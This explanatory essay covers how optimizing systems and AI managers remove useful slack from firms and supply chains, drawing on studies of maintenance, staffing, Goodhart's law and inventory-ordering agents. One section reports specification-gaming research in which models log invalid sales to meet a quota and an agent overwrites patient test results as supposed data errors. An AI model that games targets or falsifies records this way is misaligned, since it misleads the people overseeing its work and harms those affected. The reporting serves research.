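An organization in the trap has to perform worse before it can improve. Du Pont used a simulation game to let employees experience this in a few hours, and then had teams work on preventing defects. At plants that joined the program by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by 20 percent on average, while at 23 comparable plants that did not join, they rose by 7 percent. A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but its pump failures fell from more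 than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

One BP team stopped the refinery from burning off surplus butane. The fix took two weeks and $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known how to do it for eight years but believed they didn't have the time or resources.

These results probably overstate the program's benefits. Plants were not randomly assigned to the program, so those that joined may have had better managers, and much of the BP data comes from people involved in the effort. Repenning and Sterman first developed the theory from two projects at a single carmaker, although they later saw the same pattern in most of the organizations they studied. The mechanism requires only that capability decays slowly and that managers watch output more closely than capability, and both conditions are common.

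When maintenance succeeds, breakdowns become rare and the people who prevent them appear to have little to do. A member of the Du Pont team predicted that the company would take those people away as soon as the problems declined, and company-wide cost cuts did weaken the program.

### People who can take over

Staff can also back up each other and the systems they use. An employee trained in more than one job can cover for an absent colleague. An employee with practised judgment can tell when a system's answer is wrong and can work without the system for a while. A count of staff or hours does not measure either ability.

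Cross-training can be very effective, but only if workers also have spare time. Suppose a small firm has three jobs with one person in each, and each person is absent on 5 percent of days, independently of the others. If nobody can do anyone else's job, at least one job goes undone on 14 percent of days. If everyone can do all three jobs and two people have time to do all the work, work goes undone only when two or more people are absent, which happens on 0.7 percent of days.

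But two people can cover three jobs only if all three normally have time to spare. At 60 percent utilization, the three jobs add up to 1.8 people's work, which two can manage. At 90 percent they add up to 2.7, so even perfectly cross-trained colleagues would leave about a quarter of it undone. A firm that pays for cross-training and then schedules everyone to the limit wastes much of that money.

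Practised judgment matters most when a system fails or meets a situation it can't handle, as Southwest's scheduling software did in December 2022. A shop's buyer would face a smaller version of the problem if the ordering program stopped for a week. Someone who places orders regularly knows which supplier is always late and roughly how much milk to order for a hot weekend. If the program has placed every order for three years, the buyer may have forgotten these things, and a newer employee may never have learned them.

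Skills are part of what Repenning and Sterman call capability, and the same trap applies to them. Cutting training and practice frees hours immediately, while the skills fade slowly. Nobody notices a lost skill until somebody needs it, so the warning comes even later than with worn machines, which start to produce defects within months.

Practice costs money, and for a small business it may not be worth it. If the buyer places all the orders by hand one day a month, and a day of the buyer's time costs 200 euros, the practice costs 2,400 euros a year. If the program fails for one week every five years, the practised buyer has to save 12,000 euros in that week to cover the cost. A single shop probably can't lose that much in a week. If the same buyer orders for 50 shops, the required saving is only 240 euros per shop, and the practice looks worthwhile.

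Some consulting firms may be weakening the way junior staff acquire judgment. *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers*, a 2026 article from Harvard Business School Publishing, draws on 18 interviews with partners, managers and junior consultants at two large firms. Junior consultants said that AI had cut research that once took days to 30 minutes. They used to learn by watching managers plan work, test an analysis and handle difficult clients, but managers now spend much of their time checking AI output. A junior can therefore produce a polished document before learning to recognize an analysis that is plausible but weak. Juniors also joined strategy discussions earlier in their careers, which is a benefit. The interviews did not measure anyone's skills, so the risk to the supply of future managers is a reasonable inference from what people described, but not yet an observed result.

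### Where the time saved by AI goes

If AI tools save employees time, they could in principle restore the spare hours that tight scheduling removes. That depends on how employees and their managers use the time, and survey results from two countries differ.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as software development, teaching and accounting. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they used the time they saved for other tasks, and about 30 percent said they used it for the same task. Fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. Some of the work was new, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework done with AI. Tax and employment records showed no change in earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out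 average effects larger than 2 percent.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. People who had used generative AI at work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent. Those who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation between time saved and output was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers used the saved time mainly for leisure during the working day.

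Suh and Oh's own figures suggest that leisure took up only part of the saved time. If people stay at work as long as before, a 3.8 percent cut in active work should raise the idle share of the day by about 3 percentage points. Suh and Oh report a rise of 1.3 points, so much of the saved time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to other tasks or shorter days. Users in the Danish survey reported where their saved time went, while respondents in the Korean survey reported time and output for their main tasks, so the Korean survey could miss an hour that moved to something else. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, and AI tools have improved a great deal since they were conducted.

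Leisure at work is a modestly useful form of slack because people can give it up when work gets busy. In Repenning and Sterman's example, two of the six extra hours came from leisure. But that time doesn't go to maintaining machines or training people unless somebody plans for it.

A field study at a 200-person American technology company suggests that AI can also use up the slack people already have. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, regularly observed work on site over eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye described the findings in an interview with Laura Counts for the university. Employees took on work that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling what used to be pauses. They also kept several tasks going at once, with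 AI running in the background.

Often nobody had asked them to do this, and many enjoyed it at first. Looking back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye warned that extra effort can become the expected standard, and that constant switching with less recovery can impair judgment and lead to more errors. The research is still in progress and covers a single company with enthusiastic users and no comparison group, so it can't show how common the pattern is. But it does describe how a buffer can disappear without anyone deciding to cut it, such as when people work through a lunch hour that still appears on the roster.

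At the two consulting firms, many teams immediately lost the saved time to client work. The teams that coped better had leaders who temporarily lowered utilization targets while people learned the new tools. Some scheduled weekly sessions in which junior consultants taught their colleagues what they had worked out, and counted this sharing in performance reviews.

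## Why would an optimizing system remove useful slack?

An AI manager that maximized a firm's true long-run value would keep every buffer worth its cost. Ordering programs that use the critical ratio already do this for ordinary shortages. A program that could also account for floods, exhausted cashiers and customers who never return would hold buffers against those too. On this view, a program cuts useful slack because its objective or data is bad, and better optimization would fix the problem.

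An optimizing system can remove useful slack because its objective leaves things out, its records are often too short to contain rare events, and a search through many noisy estimates tends to favor options whose value has been overestimated. Even a perfect objective for one firm can leave its customers with too little protection.

### What happens to things the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this omission with a simple model. A person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off when any of them rises. Resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives an AI system a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes. The system then raises the proxy step by step, as far as resources allow.

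Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would improve the proxy, so the process can't have finished.

The lowest possible value might be tolerable, so the second theorem gives the conditions for real harm. Whatever level of well-being the person names, the system eventually pushes them below it if two things hold:

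- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded.)
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

The first holds if some technical assumptions are met and each further increase in an attribute adds less value per unit of resources than the last. The theorem applies to any optimization method, but it describes the limit of unending optimization, so it doesn't predict how soon the harm arrives.

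The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the same point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Slack is especially vulnerable because it uses the same money and hours as the things a cost objective does measure.

The earlier workshop's recovery time shows how this works. At utilization u, the workshop needs 5 × u ÷ (1 − u) days to catch up after a five-day closure. Suppose its staff cost 250,000 ÷ u euros a year, which would be 250,000 euros with no spare capacity. Suppose also that a closure happens once in five years, and that each day of recovery costs 2,500 euros in penalties and lost customers.

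| Utilization | Staff cost per year (euros) | Days to recover | Average recovery cost per year (euros) | Total per year (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 312,500 | 20 | 10,000 | 322,500 |
| 90% | 277,800 | 45 | 22,500 | 300,300 |
| 95% | 263,200 | 95 | 47,500 | 310,700 |
| 99% | 252,500 | 495 | 247,500 | 500,000 |

If the objective is staff cost alone, every row is better than the one above it. The owner would agree up to about 91 percent, because until then the program is cutting real waste. Going from 95 to 99 percent saves about 10,600 euros a year in wages but adds 200,000 euros in average recovery costs. Staff costs keep falling, so an owner who watches only that figure cannot tell where to stop.

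Russell's warning has critics. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, grants that extremes are likely when a system maximizes or minimizes something, but suggests that a target with a merely plausible value might not lead to them. For example, a program told to keep staff costs below 280,000 euros could stop cutting once utilization reached 90 percent. The extreme can also be too much slack, since a program told never to run out of milk, with no mention of cost, would fill the stockroom with it.

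Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that extremes are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty does protect some slack. An ordering program holds safety stock because it can't predict demand and shortages lower its score. But if recovery time doesn't affect the score, uncertainty about recovery time gives the program no reason to keep spare capacity.

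### What happens to events that the records leave out

An objective can include every relevant cost and still fail if the data contain no example of an event that causes one of those costs. Suppose a disruption has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year and would cost a firm without a buffer €40,000. A buffer that would prevent the whole loss costs €1,000 a year. Without it, the firm loses an average of 0.05 × €40,000 = €2,000 a year, so the buffer saves twice what it costs.

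Suppose a program has two years of records. The chance that they contain no disruption is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. If they contain none, the buffer cost 2 over the two years and prevented nothing, so removing it appears to save money and lose nothing.

The remaining records are misleading too. One disruption in two years suggests a 50 percent yearly risk, which would make the buffer worth 20 a year instead of 2. The estimate is right on average across all possible records, but each firm has only one record, and nine firms in ten would see a reason to cut the buffer.

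A firm would need 14 years of data for a better-than-even chance of seeing a disruption, and 59 years for a 95 percent chance. By then it would probably have changed its suppliers, products and buildings, so the early data would no longer reflect how it operates.

A buffer that works is also hard to justify from the firm's accounts, because the loss of 40 that it prevents in a disruption never appears there. A program that learns from sales and costs would therefore treat the year as ordinary. To correct this, someone has to record that the firm used the buffer and estimate what would have happened without it.

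The mistake is treating a quiet record as proof of safety. Suppose a manager has reason, perhaps from an insurer's figures, to be 80 percent sure that the 5 percent risk is real, and assigns the other 20 percent to there being no risk. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, two quiet years should lower that confidence only to 78 percent. The expected saving is then 0.78 × 2, or about 1.6 a year, which still exceeds the buffer's cost. A program could do the same calculation if somebody gave it the 80 percent estimate.

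### Robust to the expected, fragile to the rest

When records do contain disruptions, a program can tune its buffers too closely to those particular disruptions. In *Highly optimized tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied systems that engineering or natural selection has optimized to perform well in an uncertain environment. They suggested that trade-offs between yield, resource costs and tolerance to risk lead to designs that allow occasional very large failures.

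One of their models is a forest on a grid. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, and empty squares act as firebreaks. A designer who knows where sparks usually land gets the most timber by planting densely and putting the few firebreaks around the risky places. Most fires then stay small, but a spark in an area the designer thought safe can burn much of the forest because the designer put no firebreaks there.

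Suppose a shop has 10,000 euros to spend on buffers, and its records show three milk shortages but no failure of the card reader. A program that tunes the shop's reserves to those records will spend the money on milk. General-purpose slack is particularly vulnerable to this kind of tuning. An extra trained employee or spare cash probably looks less efficient than a specific buffer against any single recorded event, though either would also help with events that aren't in the records.

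Some of this may reflect a mathematical limit. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that networks with linear dynamics can't maximize both performance and robustness to changes in their own connections. A firm is not a linear network, so the result is only an analogy for staffing and stock.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

A program can cut useful slack even when its objective is complete and its estimates are right on average, because it picks whichever option looks best, and an option can look best by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect the result to be worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased.

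If three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

The problem shrinks as the options' true values grow further apart, though more slowly than the original paper indicated. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in Smith and Winkler's simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, and the best option is chosen only 73 percent of the time.

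The optimizer's curse can remove useful slack. Suppose a firm has ten spare posts that each cost 40,000 euros a year and prevent 50,000 euros of losses, so all ten are worth keeping. The firm knows the wages exactly but has to estimate the losses each post prevents, and its estimation errors have a standard deviation of 10,000 euros. The lowest of ten such estimates averages about 34,600 euros. A program that cuts the post with that estimate would typically report a gain of 5,400 euros a year, while the firm would lose 10,000. There is an 82 percent chance that at least one of the ten posts will appear to cost more than it saves.

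The curse can also favour slack. A program that compared ten ways to add a buffer would tend to choose one whose benefits it had overestimated. In the earlier example, the curse favours cuts because the program is searching for cuts, and because the saving is certain while the harm is an estimate.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate toward what is typical, using Bayesian methods:

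adjusted estimate = typical value + weight × (estimate − typical value)

weight = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the losses that posts prevent average 50,000 euros, and the true values have a standard deviation of 5,000 between posts, the weight on each post's estimate is 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 0.2. An estimate of 34,600 euros then becomes about 46,900, and the firm keeps the post. To use this remedy, the firm needs a reasonable idea of the average, which is hard to get for reserves that matter once in twenty years.

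### How a good measure goes bad

The optimizer's curse is closely related to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in describing four mechanisms behind the law, each of which can affect slack.

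In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the highest proxy score partly selects for error. The ten posts are an example.

In **extremal** error, optimization pushes the system outside the range where the correlation holds. A hospital whose departments had always run below 90 percent occupancy would find no link between crowding and deaths in its records. A program trained on those records could fill the wards to 97 percent, past the point where the German study found deaths rise. *Embedded Agency* describes this error as harder to anticipate than regressional error, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimization pushes it further.

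In a **causal** failure, the proxy and the goal move together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. If firms with more inventory are less profitable only because unsold goods pile up at struggling firms, a program that cuts inventory to raise profit removes only a symptom and may leave the firm exposed to shortages.

In the adversarial case, people respond to the measure by gaming it. Samuele Murtinu's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to "Game the System"?* (INFORMS, 2025) describes Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off to trigger higher prices. Murtinu argues that employees can use AI to reduce their effort while still appearing productive. This can preserve slack that managers can't see, while the program cuts the reserve listed openly on the roster.

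The harm from the regressional kind depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is weak, and pushing up the measure achieves less of the goal than the score suggests. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scores a better score goes with a worse outcome.

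Disruption costs may well have this shape, since they are zero in most years and very high in a few. If a company ranks its branches by last year's profit, some of those at the very top may be there because they kept no reserve in a year when nothing went wrong.

### Do current AI systems exploit flawed objectives?

Rostering and ordering programs cannot detect that their objective is incomplete. A language model can read "cut costs" and infer that the owner still wants a working business. But recent tests show that many models pursue the measurable target even when they have good evidence that it isn't what people want.

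Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent reaches the last day of the quarter without enough valid sales to meet its quota, and can meet it only by logging an invalid one. Every leading model they tested used such exploits in most of the settings. In four before-and-after pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. Giving models a way to withdraw from the task, or telling them not to use a particular exploit, made exploitation less common but did not eliminate it.

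*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) examines situations closer to that of an AI manager. In each of its 40 scenarios, agents had a performance target that conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Five of the scenarios were in logistics, supply chains and industry. In a medical trial scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients but found only 30. It claimed that the other 25 patients' test results were data entry errors and overwrote them.

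Rates of serious violations among 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and most models had rates of at least 25 percent. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors, with higher rates in four product families and lower rates in five. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the individual scores matter less than the spread between them.

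AI agents are much more likely to break a rule they find in a document than one the user gives them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. The same rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the agent came across. When software kept urging them to finish, the agents broke the rule in 8.5 percent of runs if the user had stated it and in 43.6 percent if it was in the document. In 98 percent of the violations, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. Many firms keep their rules about minimum stock and staffing in internal documents like these.

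Exploit rates were lower in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), ranging from zero to 13.9 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 games and found that a model's behaviour with one kind of flaw did not predict its behaviour with another. A good score on an office test is therefore weak evidence about how a model would run a warehouse.

All these tests check whether an agent breaks rules or obviously cheats. An agent that cuts a reserve nobody mentioned does neither, so the tests could miss it. A model that behaves badly under a sales quota might still be careful with stock, and several recent agents hold too much of it.

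### When other people bear the cost

So far, the owner has borne the loss when a buffer disappears. But some of a buffer's value goes to other firms, and an AI manager that maximized its owner's true long-run profit would ignore that value, as the owner would.

Suppose a supplier can add spare capacity for 10 a year. The capacity would save the supplier 7 a year in lost orders and its customers 6 in stoppages. The total benefit of 13 exceeds the cost, but the supplier declines because its own share is only 7. A customer with enough knowledge and bargaining power could arrange to pay the difference, much as Toyota compensated its suppliers for holding chips.

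Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024) show in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* that prices make this worse. In their model, suppliers choose how much capacity to build before they know what demand and supply conditions will be. Extra capacity lowers a supplier's costs during a shortage, but competition forces it to pass part of the saving on to customers. A supplier with little capacity can raise its prices during the shortage, which protects its profit. Suppliers foresee this and tend to build too little.

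Customers can partly protect themselves by ordering ahead, but no market insures them against every shock. Capponi and colleagues find that the resulting capacity is below what a planner would choose, even if the planner knows no more than the firms and nobody minds risk. The gap remains even without rare disasters. When they add disasters, the network withstands small and moderate shocks well but fails in a large one. The planner wouldn't prepare for every contingency either, since that would cost too much. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of the gap in any real industry.

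Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, study how failures spread when products need several specialized parts. In their simplest case, every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability x, and the suppliers depend on suppliers of their own. If a share r of suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is

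[1 − (1 − x × r)²]²

Here x × r is the chance that a given supplier can produce and also delivers. The inner bracket squared is the chance that both suppliers of an input fail. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of getting one input, and squaring the result gives the chance of getting both inputs. Repeating the calculation for each step of the supply chain gives the following results.

| Chance that each relationship works | Firms able to produce, ten steps deep | Firms able to produce, endlessly deep |
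|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 42% | 0% |
| 75% | Almost none | 0% |

Elliott and colleagues call the sudden drop in very deep supply chains a *precipice*. In a ten-step chain, the drop is less sudden but still steep. Firms can strengthen their relationships by preparing for risks or finding more partners, and a supplier's spare capacity would presumably help too.

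A planner who cared about the whole economy would never stop investing near the precipice, because a little more investment there brings an enormous benefit. Individual firms can end up there because each considers only its own profit, and it doesn't take an unlucky coincidence of conditions. Suppose one firm in the ten-step chain lets the strength of its relationships fall from 90 to 80 percent while every other firm stays at 90. It can still produce about 90 percent of the time, so the saving might well be worth it to that firm. If every firm does the same, each can produce only 42 percent of the time.

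Firms that use similar AI systems are more likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose five firms each have a 20 percent chance of cutting a particular reserve too far. If their AI managers err independently, all five firms cut too far in about one case in 3,000. If all five use the same program with the same flaw, they all do so in one case in five. On average, one firm makes the mistake either way, but when only one runs short, the other four may be able to lend it stock.

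Businesses that use the same program could also end up relying on the same backup. If five shops each replace their emergency stock with a promise of 200 units from the same second supplier, each plan looks sound on its own. But if a flood cuts off the regular supply to all five, they will need 1,000 units, and the second supplier may have only 200. The retail trials of learned ordering systems can't reveal this danger, because each took place inside a single company.

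### What changes when the manager is software

Human managers also have all these weaknesses. Firms have long written incomplete contracts with people, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explicitly compares that problem to the design of AI objectives. Smith and Winkler wrote about decision analysis, where people make the final choice. A manager who removes the buffer against a disruption with a 5 percent chance of happening each year, then changes jobs after two years, has a 90 percent chance of leaving before anything goes wrong. Human managers may have produced IndiGo's thin rosters without any AI.

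Software could even improve decisions about slack. Jensen's main worry about spare cash was that managers would use it to build bigger departments, a motive that software lacks. Software can also apply the Bayesian corrections that people tend to skip, and it can test a staffing plan against a thousand simulated floods, but only if someone includes floods in the simulation.

But software can search much further. If it examined a thousand spare posts instead of ten, with the same errors in the estimates, the lowest estimate of losses prevented would average about 17,600 euros instead of 34,600. That post would look very wasteful, although it is worth as much as the others. Software that logs activity every few minutes can also find partly hidden reserves that a human supervisor would overlook, which are the least likely to appear in anybody's objective.

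Speed matters because owners need time to notice a problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep gaining from an incomplete proxy by regularly revising it to cover whatever matters most at the time. Their proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too much between revisions.

Suppose a program raises the workshop's utilization by half a percentage point a week, starting from 90 percent. An owner who reviews it after four weeks finds utilization at 92 percent and recovery time up from 45 days to 58. One who waits 13 weeks finds 96.5 percent and 138 days. The chief executive of WheelsCo waited three or four months before cutting even temporary staff, but a rostering program can act on the next forecast unless somebody builds in a delay.

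## Do AI agents that order stock hold too little or too much?

The learned ordering policies at Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com held less stock than the systems they replaced. But in simulations published since August 2025, many language-model agents held more stock than they would have by following a simple formula, and the extra usually cost more than it saved. A few held too little and lost sales. Much of this happens because the agents barely adjust their stock when the cost of running out changes, and some lose track of goods they have already ordered.

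### A formula and a language model, separately and together

Baek and colleagues built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems that each involve one product. Of these, 720 use computer-generated demand that follows one of ten patterns, such as steady sales, a sudden jump or a gradual decline. The other 600 use a year of weekly sales for 200 clothing items from the retailer H&M, with a description of each item and the dates. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or after a random delay. In the problems with random delays, one order in four never arrives.

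The formula is an order-up-to policy with a cap on each order. It estimates demand from all past sales and assumes that suppliers deliver when they promised. A language model can replace the formula, revise its recommendation, or supply forecasts and leave the final calculation to the formula. Baek and colleagues divided each method's total profit by the profit from meeting all demand without ever holding a leftover unit, and scored a loss as zero. A score of 1 is out of reach in practice. The scores below are theirs, except the one for Grok on its own, which comes from *SabreAgent* (2026), a later paper on the same benchmark.

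| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.460 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.514 | 0.461 |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.458 |

Gemini and Grok did best when they could see the formula's recommendation and override it. In a classroom experiment, people who made the final decision on that combination's orders did even better. GPT-5 Mini scored about the same in every role, which suggests that it mostly ignored the formula.

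The language models gained most when deliveries were unreliable. With random delays, the formula scored 0.154 and Gemini alone scored 0.353. In one problem, the formula produced an order of zero because it counted 936 units as in transit. Gemini identified several orders as long overdue, estimated that only 390 units would arrive, and ordered 210 more.

When every order took a predictable four periods to arrive, the formula was clearly better. *SabreAgent* reports that on computer-generated demand, the formula scored 0.536 in that setting and Grok alone scored 0.317, although Grok was slightly ahead when goods arrived immediately. An agent that waits four periods for a delivery has to keep track of what it has already ordered, and language models can struggle with this.

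They also sometimes mistake random variation for a trend. In one problem, demand varied around a steady average of 100 units and happened to reach 145 in the ninth period. Gemini forecast 145 to 150 for the tenth, but demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

### Stock that hardly changes with the cost of running out

The most relevant result for slack is how often each method tested by Baek and colleagues ended a period with stock left. They told the agents what a missed sale and a leftover unit would cost, and set the critical ratio at 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95. In a simple case, this ratio equals the share of periods that should end with some stock left.

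| Method | Ratio 0.50 | Ratio 0.80 | Ratio 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast alone | 0.747 | 0.796 | 0.825 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.581 |

At a ratio of 0.50, being a unit short costs as much as having a unit left over. At 0.95, it costs 19 times as much. Gemini had stock left in 2.8 percent more of the periods at 0.95 than at 0.50.

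These shares can't show exactly how far each agent was from the right amount. Baek and colleagues caution that delivery delays prevent any method from matching the critical ratio, so they compare only how much each share moves. Even the formula reached only 0.597 when the ratio was 0.95, so Gemini's 0.764 doesn't prove that it held too little. But the formula's share moved by 12.7 points, compared with 7.8 for Grok and 3.7 for GPT-5 Mini.

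At 0.50, where the ideal was to have stock left in half of the periods, Gemini and Grok had stock left in about three out of four. Lost deliveries would normally lower that share, so both were probably holding too much. GPT-5 Mini was close to the ideal at 0.50. At 0.95 it had stock left slightly less often than the formula did, so of the three it is the most likely to have held too little.

Suppose a shop gets a delivery every morning and its daily demand is normally distributed, with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 25. An agent always stocks 117 units, enough to meet demand on three days out of four. If the critical ratio is 0.50, the best stock is 100, so the agent holds 17 units too many and its combined cost of leftovers and shortages is about 22 percent higher than necessary. If the ratio is 0.95, the best stock is 141, so the agent holds 24 too few and its cost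 is about 77 percent higher than necessary. This fixed rule gives too much slack to items that hardly need it and too little to items for which shortages are most costly.

In the benchmark, excess stock lowered scores most when unsold units were expensive to store and deliveries were slow. With steady demand, a four-period delay and a ratio of 0.50, which means that storing an unsold unit for one period costs as much as a sale earns, Gemini on its own scored 0.015 and the formula scored 0.519. When the ratio was 0.95, which means that storage costs a nineteenth of what a sale earns, the scores were 0.842 and 0.876.

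When Gemini supplied forecasts and the formula chose the order, Gemini became more responsive, and its share moved by 10.5 points. The other two models improved in the same way. The weakness therefore seems to be in converting a cost into an order quantity, which ordinary software does well.

### The same habit in older models and in people

People make a similar mistake. In the *newsvendor problem*, a shop orders once for a single selling period and throws away whatever is left. Experiments since 2000 have found that people order too close to average demand, so they order too little when the profit margin is high and too much when it is low.

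Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small LLaMA model on a stock-ordering problem. In one version, demand could be anything from 1 to 300 units, and the best order was 225 at a high margin and 75 at a low one. GPT-4 ordered too little at the high margin, averaging 182 units, and too much at the low one, averaging 175. People in the original experiment ordered 177 and 134. The best order differed by 150 units between the two margins, but GPT-4's orders differed by 7 and people's by 43.

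The models' explanations for their orders often cited "balance". After a day of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best quantity was 75, and its explanation was that this balanced profit against inventory risk. Some models calculated the right quantity and then ordered a different amount.

The bias depended on the details of the problem. When demand followed a skewed distribution, GPT-4o ordered an average of 166 units at the high margin, where the best order was 165, and 139 at the low margin, where the best was 135. When demand ranged from 901 to 1,200 and no order could lose money, GPT-4o came within about one unit of the best order at both margins. Liu and colleagues attribute the biases to the models' architecture, but a model that can order almost perfectly in one version of the problem may need a better prompt more than a different architecture.

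Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models and measured how strongly average demand pulled on their orders:

order = average demand + (1 − a) × (best order − average demand)

The value a measures how far an agent's order is pulled from the best order (a = 0) toward average demand (a = 1). GPT-4o had values of 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, and GPT-4.1 had 0.405. DeepSeek-V3 had 1.375, so its orders went past average demand, even further from the best order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull toward average demand. Prompting Qwen-2.5-72B to reflect more carefully cut its value from 0.7 to about 0.26.

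A second AIM-Bench test ran over many periods, with random demand and delivery times. The table gives average stock as a multiple of one period's demand.

| Model | Average stock | Periods out of stock | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

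Qwen held too much stock and DeepSeek held too little. GPT-4o did both. On average it held nearly twice as much stock as GPT-4.1, but it also ran out nearly twice as often, because it held stock at the wrong times. GPT-4o had the highest cost of the five models, although its average stock level alone would make it look cautious.

### When several agents order from each other

Ordering becomes harder when suppliers are reacting too. The *beer game*, a training exercise from the 1960s, puts four players in charge of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each sees only the orders from the next company down the chain, and goods take weeks to arrive. A player who runs short places a large order, sees nothing arrive the next week and orders again. Eventually all the orders arrive at once. Orders therefore swing more widely at each step toward the factory, a pattern called the *bullwhip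 effect*.

All five models that Zhao, Xie and colleagues tested produced this effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had done best on the newsvendor problem, produced the largest swings. Letting the companies see information about their partners reduced the swings considerably.

Later results partly contradict the idea that language models inherit human ordering mistakes. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), older models ran up roughly twice the costs of student teams who played the same game. Without extra help, two newer models with stronger reasoning beat the students, GPT-5 mini with costs 33 percent lower and Qwen-3 4B with costs 77 percent lower.

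The newer models were still unreliable. Over 30 runs with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Long and colleagues asked Qwen-3 4B for each order 100 times and used the most common answer, but this didn't make its runs more consistent. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, overreact to unfilled orders and neglect goods already on the way. Giving each agent a fixed budget cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 percent, so ordering too much was at least part of the problem.

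### Four companies and a typhoon

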